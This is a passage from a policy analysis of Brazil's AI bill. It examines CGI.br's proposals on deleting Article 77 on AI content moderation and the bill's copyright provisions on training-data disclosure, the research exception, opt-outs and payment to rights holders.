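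CGI.br has an institutional interest in a seat, which would give it more influence over AI regulation. Its experience is relevant, but the note does not compare CGI.br with other candidates or explain how a committee with many government members would fit on a body meant to represent civil society, industry and affected people. Mielli's roles also overlap. At the January meeting she said that AI centres funded by CGI.br would certainly take part in her ministry's planned centre for algorithmic transparency, and that the bill's council of experts should play a leading role in it.

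### Content moderation and Article 77

Online platforms use AI to help decide which posts to remove or restrict. Article 77 leaves the regulation of this use to separate legislation. CGI.br interprets this to mean that the AI law would not apply to moderation systems, so regulators could not add them to the high-risk list.

The committee wants to delete the whole article. It argues that these systems can harm individuals and society, and that preventing a regulator from acting when AI violates freedom of expression contradicts the bill's principles. Mielli also defended the deletion in January 2026, but the minutes do not record her reasons.

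Deleting the article would not by itself make moderation high-risk. Users would gain the basic rights in Article 5, but they could demand an explanation for a removed post under Article 6 only if regulators classified moderation as high-risk. The Senate has made that classification harder to justify. Under an earlier draft, regulators would have considered risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism, but the rapporteur removed this criterion in the deal of December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported. Regulators would have to rely on other criteria, such as harm to children or vulnerable groups.

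CGI.br qualifies its proposal by saying that any moderation rules would have to be coordinated with the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, and with any future platform law. Faulhaber had raised a similar concern in January, because the committee was already drafting guidelines on regulating social networks.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court approved a new interpretation of Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the provision on platforms' liability for what users post. After the full ruling came out that November, NIC.br asked the court to define terms such as "duty of care" and "systemic failure", according to CGI.br's minutes. If an AI regulator wrote moderation rules before these terms were clear, platforms could face conflicting duties.

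The main argument against deleting Article 77 is the risk of censorship. A regulator that sets duties for moderation systems could gain indirect influence over which posts stay online, and platforms might remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. Senator Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, raised freedom of expression in December 2024 when he objected to the bill's passages on information integrity. The remarks Brasil de Fato reported were not about Article 77, but the same concern applies to deleting it.

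The committee also appeals to freedom of expression, since automated moderation can silence lawful speech without a state order. CGI.br's proposal does not distinguish between a regulatory duty to explain removals, which would carry little risk of censorship, and a duty to suppress certain opinions, which would carry a high risk.

Mielli's criticism of Meta shows why leaving moderation to another law may not be enough. She represented CGI.br at the Attorney General's hearing in January 2025, where she spoke about platforms, not the AI bill. Meta had ended its partnerships with fact-checkers and relaxed its hate speech rules. According to Congresso em Foco, Mielli called this a setback in the fight against disinformation, hate speech and content that could endanger lives. She also criticised Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, for restarting the debate on PL 2630/2020, a bill to regulate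 platforms, after four years of work. She said that text should at least have served as a starting point.

Article 77 would leave AI moderation to existing rules such as the Marco Civil until Congress passes a specific law. In November 2025 Mielli criticised the delay of this kind of law, telling the councillors that the government had postponed its own bill on digital services, which was still under internal review. She did not mention Article 77 in the reported remarks.

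## Whether AI developers must pay for copyrighted works

The Senate text would require AI companies to pay for protected works they use to develop their systems, but it leaves the price to negotiation. The rules, in Articles 62 to 66 of the bill before Brazil's National Congress, cover copyright and the related rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters.

The effect of these articles depends on who uses a work and why. For example, a company might copy Brazilian news stories and songs to train a chatbot that writes text and lyrics for paying subscribers. A public university might copy the same material to study how the language of news and songs has changed over fifty years.

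### Disclosing the works used

Under Article 62, a developer that uses protected content must publish a summary of that content on an easily accessible website. The company would have to do this, but the university probably would not if it only published its findings, because the bill defines a developer as someone who builds a system to put it on the market or use it in a service. If the university offered its model to the public, even for free, it would probably count as a developer.

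The article doesn't say how detailed the summary must be. Regulators would decide that later, and companies could withhold trade secrets. A summary that mentioned only "Brazilian music" would not tell a composer whether the company had used her songs.

The Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, argues that disclosure could expose sensitive information about a company's data and methods. It says this would hurt startups and smaller firms most, because such information may be their main competitive advantage. It wants developers to name only the databases they used. The protection for trade secrets already addresses part of this objection, and naming a database may reveal little if the database contains millions of works.

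Sérgio Branco, co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, spoke on 3 August 2026 at a hearing of the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress. According to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), he called transparency about training data essential for trust in AI and said it should not be seen only as a right of copyright holders. He also warned against rules that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

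### The exception for research

The bill defines text and data mining as the highly automated extraction and analysis of large amounts of data to find patterns and correlations. Article 63 lets scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works for AI research and development without infringing copyright. They must meet three conditions:

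- they have lawful access to the works;
- they have no commercial purpose;
- they use only what they need, without harming the holders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works.

They must also store their copies securely, keep them only as long as necessary and not display or distribute the works.

The university's study would probably qualify if its library subscribed to the newspapers and had lawful copies of the songs, but not if the researchers used pirated files. A free song generator trained by the same university might not qualify either, because its songs could compete with the originals.

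The company cannot use the exception, even by giving the work to a research institute it controls. Article 63 excludes institutions linked to or controlled by for-profit AI suppliers. It is less clear whether a research grant from such a supplier would count as a link. Companies can mine works without permission only to combat copyright violations, for example by searching for pirated songs.

Article 1 excludes systems used in research and development from the AI law until they reach the market, although existing copyright law still applies to them. Read literally, Article 1 could therefore deny the university the exception in Article 63. The drafters probably did not intend that, since the exception exists for research, but the wording is open to dispute.

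In *Audiência Pública*, his slides for a public hearing, the lawyer Luca Schirru raised another gap by asking why the exception leaves out journalism, since reporters also mine data, for example to fight disinformation. He distinguished this mining from the training of commercial generative AI. Researchers and reporters look for patterns, which do not replace the original works, whereas a generative system produces the same kind of material it was trained on and may replace those works.

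Schirru also cited a 2021 study by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, which found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need the rights holders' express consent. The finding supports an exception for universities but does not show that companies need one.

### The three-step test

Publishers argue that Article 63 is too broad and violates Brazil's treaty obligations. They rely on the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. A country can allow people to use works without permission only if the exception passes every step:

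1. It applies only in certain special cases.
2. It does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, for example by replacing sales.
3. It does not unreasonably harm the legitimate interests of the rights holder.

The publishers say Article 63 fails the first step because it allows many kinds of institutions to use works on a large scale, for any kind of AI training and at every stage of a system's production.

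Their case is weaker on the other two steps, because Article 63's conditions include similar limits. For example, the exception would no longer protect the university if its copying damaged newspaper sales. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether non-commercial AI research by a long list of institutions is still a "special case".

The Instituto Millenium, by contrast, says the ban on commercial purposes would make it harder for Brazilian companies to train AI and compete. It wants the exception to cover any organisation, including companies. Critics of the Senate's approach also point to Japan, which allows data mining for AI development without the rights holders' prior consent.

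Extending the exception in Article 63 to companies would strengthen the publishers' treaty objection. It would also weaken Article 64, because rights holders can refuse only the uses that Article 63 does not cover.

### The right to refuse

Article 64 lets rights holders prohibit the use of their works to develop AI systems. A newspaper could refuse a company, but not a university that met the bill's conditions for research. The article does not specify whether a company needs permission from rights holders who have not prohibited the use.

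A composer's refusal may also come too late, because she may not learn that the company used her songs until it publishes its summary. Under Article 64, a prohibition after training does not release the company from liability for damages, but the article does not specify whether the company must retrain its model without the songs.

The article also lacks a procedure for rights holders to refuse the use of their works. In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed letting them refuse easily, for each work and by automated means. The Senate's final text does not include this wording, so a composer might have to write to every AI company separately. When Cade, Brazil's competition authority, inquired into Google's use of news, media outlets reported that they could not opt out.

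### Who pays, and how much

Article 65 requires "AI agents", a term that covers developers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems, to pay for protected content they use in mining, training or development. A company that used articles and songs in this way would owe money to their rights holders. A university would probably owe nothing for its research, although Article 65, unlike Article 64, does not expressly exempt uses covered by Article 63.

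The bill sets no rate or minimum payment, but the payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and take into account the company's size and how far its system's results compete with the originals. A large company whose chatbot replaces news reading should therefore pay more than a startup whose tool sorts articles by topic. A newspaper could negotiate with an AI company directly, while composers could bargain together through the associations that manage their rights. Rights holders could also license their works for free. The bill's article on payment names no one to set the price if the two sides cannot agree.

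Copyright holders can claim payment only if they live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. The bill bases this condition partly on the reciprocity rule in Article 2 of the current copyright law, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 9.610, de 19 de fevereiro de 1998* (1998). If a foreign country has no similar right to payment, an AI company would owe nothing under Article 65 for songs by musicians who live there. This could give the company a reason to train on fewer Brazilian works.

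That would conflict with one of the goals that Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, presented to the Chamber. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, he wanted the new technology to incorporate Brazilian culture. He also wanted authors to receive a fair share of the value from commercial generative AI, without restrictions on innovation.

Schirru doubts that licences can compensate everyone affected. A company could train its model abroad or use synthetic data, and so may have less to pay for in Brazil. Large media groups can sign contracts with AI companies, but many authors have little bargaining power, and the associations do not represent all of them. He is studying a charge on large commercial generative systems, possibly based on their revenue, though the bill does not include one. The money could support culture, public AI research and a basic income for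 creative workers, which could help a freelance writer whom no AI company would approach for a licence.

Article 66 covers a separate issue, the use of people's images and voices. AI systems that use recordings of identifiable people must respect those people's personality rights under the Civil Code. A company licensed to train on a singer's recording would therefore not necessarily be allowed to imitate her voice.

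### Support from artists and the news industry

Artists campaigned for the bill in the Senate. On the day of the final vote, the singers Marina Sena, Paula Fernandes and Otto and the actor Paulo Betti were among those who met Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. About 40 associations of content creators had also formed the Frente pela Inteligência Artificial Responsável (front for responsible AI). Congresso em Foco reported that the front asked for disclosure, a right to refuse and payment. The Senate text includes all three.

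The singer Marisa Monte also wrote to Congress. In *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, she called the unpaid use of works a vast expropriation that had given free material to the world's most powerful companies. She cited a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, that rights holders would lose a total of R$64 billion by 2028. CISAC represents people who would benefit from payment, and the forecast does not show how much Article 65 would raise.

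Paulo Rosa (2024), president of the record industry association Pro-Música Brasil, made a similar argument about power. He wrote that the main AI companies are well-funded global giants, so the cultural sector needs regulation to protect it. The Instituto Millenium, by contrast, says that startups and society as a whole would bear the costs. Both could be right, because Article 65 applies to large and small companies alike, although negotiators must consider a company's size.

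News organisations are also concerned because a chatbot's summary can satisfy readers who would otherwise visit the original site. Participants at the August 2026 hearing discussed payment for journalists and other content producers (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). A speaker at a Chamber hearing in September 2025 had already linked the issue to the survival of news sources (Câmara dos Deputados, transcript, 2025).

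Article 65 might cover such summaries as well as training, since Article 62 defines "development" to include the application of AI systems. But the money would go to whoever holds the rights. If the newspaper holds them, its reporters would receive a share only if their contracts or other rules provided for one.

### What Mielli and the committee have said

Mielli has made no known statement on copyright or on payment for creative works and journalism. In 2023 she complained that users do not know which data went into a language model. Article 62 of the bill could partly address this, but her complaint was about users' understanding of AI and does not show that she supports payment.

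The committee has said little more. Its November 2025 note on the bill does not mention copyright. In January 2026 Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, said CGI.br should examine the subject, according to its minutes. Percival Henriques, from civil society, said it was missing from the bill, although the Senate text has a section on it. Laura Schertel, an invited expert, thought agreement was possible even on copyright. She recommended that Congress approve certain pillars of the law and leave the details for later.

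CGI.br took a similar position in its technical note. It stresses the importance of the copyright section and says that an AI law must set a basic framework of rights and duties for AI's effects on copyright, while more detailed rules may follow later. In that passage, CGI.br does not mention payment or take a side on how broad the research exception should be.

The brevity may reflect the note's limited purpose. According to CGI.br's minutes, Mielli told the councillors in February that CGI.br had not set out to analyse the whole bill, only to suggest some improvements. In January, Juliana Oms, a committee adviser, had said that the AI working group could turn to copyright if the Chamber did not vote in February.

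### The proposal to remove the section

In July 2026 Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright commission of the lawyers' institute IAB, warned that the Chamber was discussing whether to remove all or part of the copyright section. In *Indicação 76/2026*, Gandelman (2026) argued that the removal could endanger rights protected by the Constitution, international treaties and existing law, and asked the institute to examine the matter. She did not name the deputies behind the idea or give their reasons.

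The Chamber had not decided on the proposal by August 2026. In June its president, Hugo Motta, said that progress on the bill depended on talks with the Senate, Lins reported. At the August hearing, the Social Communication Council was still waiting for the rapporteur's report, according to a Senado Federal transcript. No published Chamber version without the section has been found. If the deputies removed the section, the bill would return to the Senate, which could restore the articles.

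Removing the copyright provisions from the bill would leave the 1998 copyright law in force, so not all AI training would become free or legal. The newspaper and composers could still sue the company, but they would have no summary of its training data to help prove their case, and a court would have to decide whether training required permission or payment. The university would lose its explicit exception.

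Removing the whole section without a replacement would conflict with CGI.br's position that an AI law must set a basic framework for copyright. Removing only Article 65 might not, because the rules on disclosure, research and refusal would remain. CGI.br has not said whether those rules would be enough without a right to payment.
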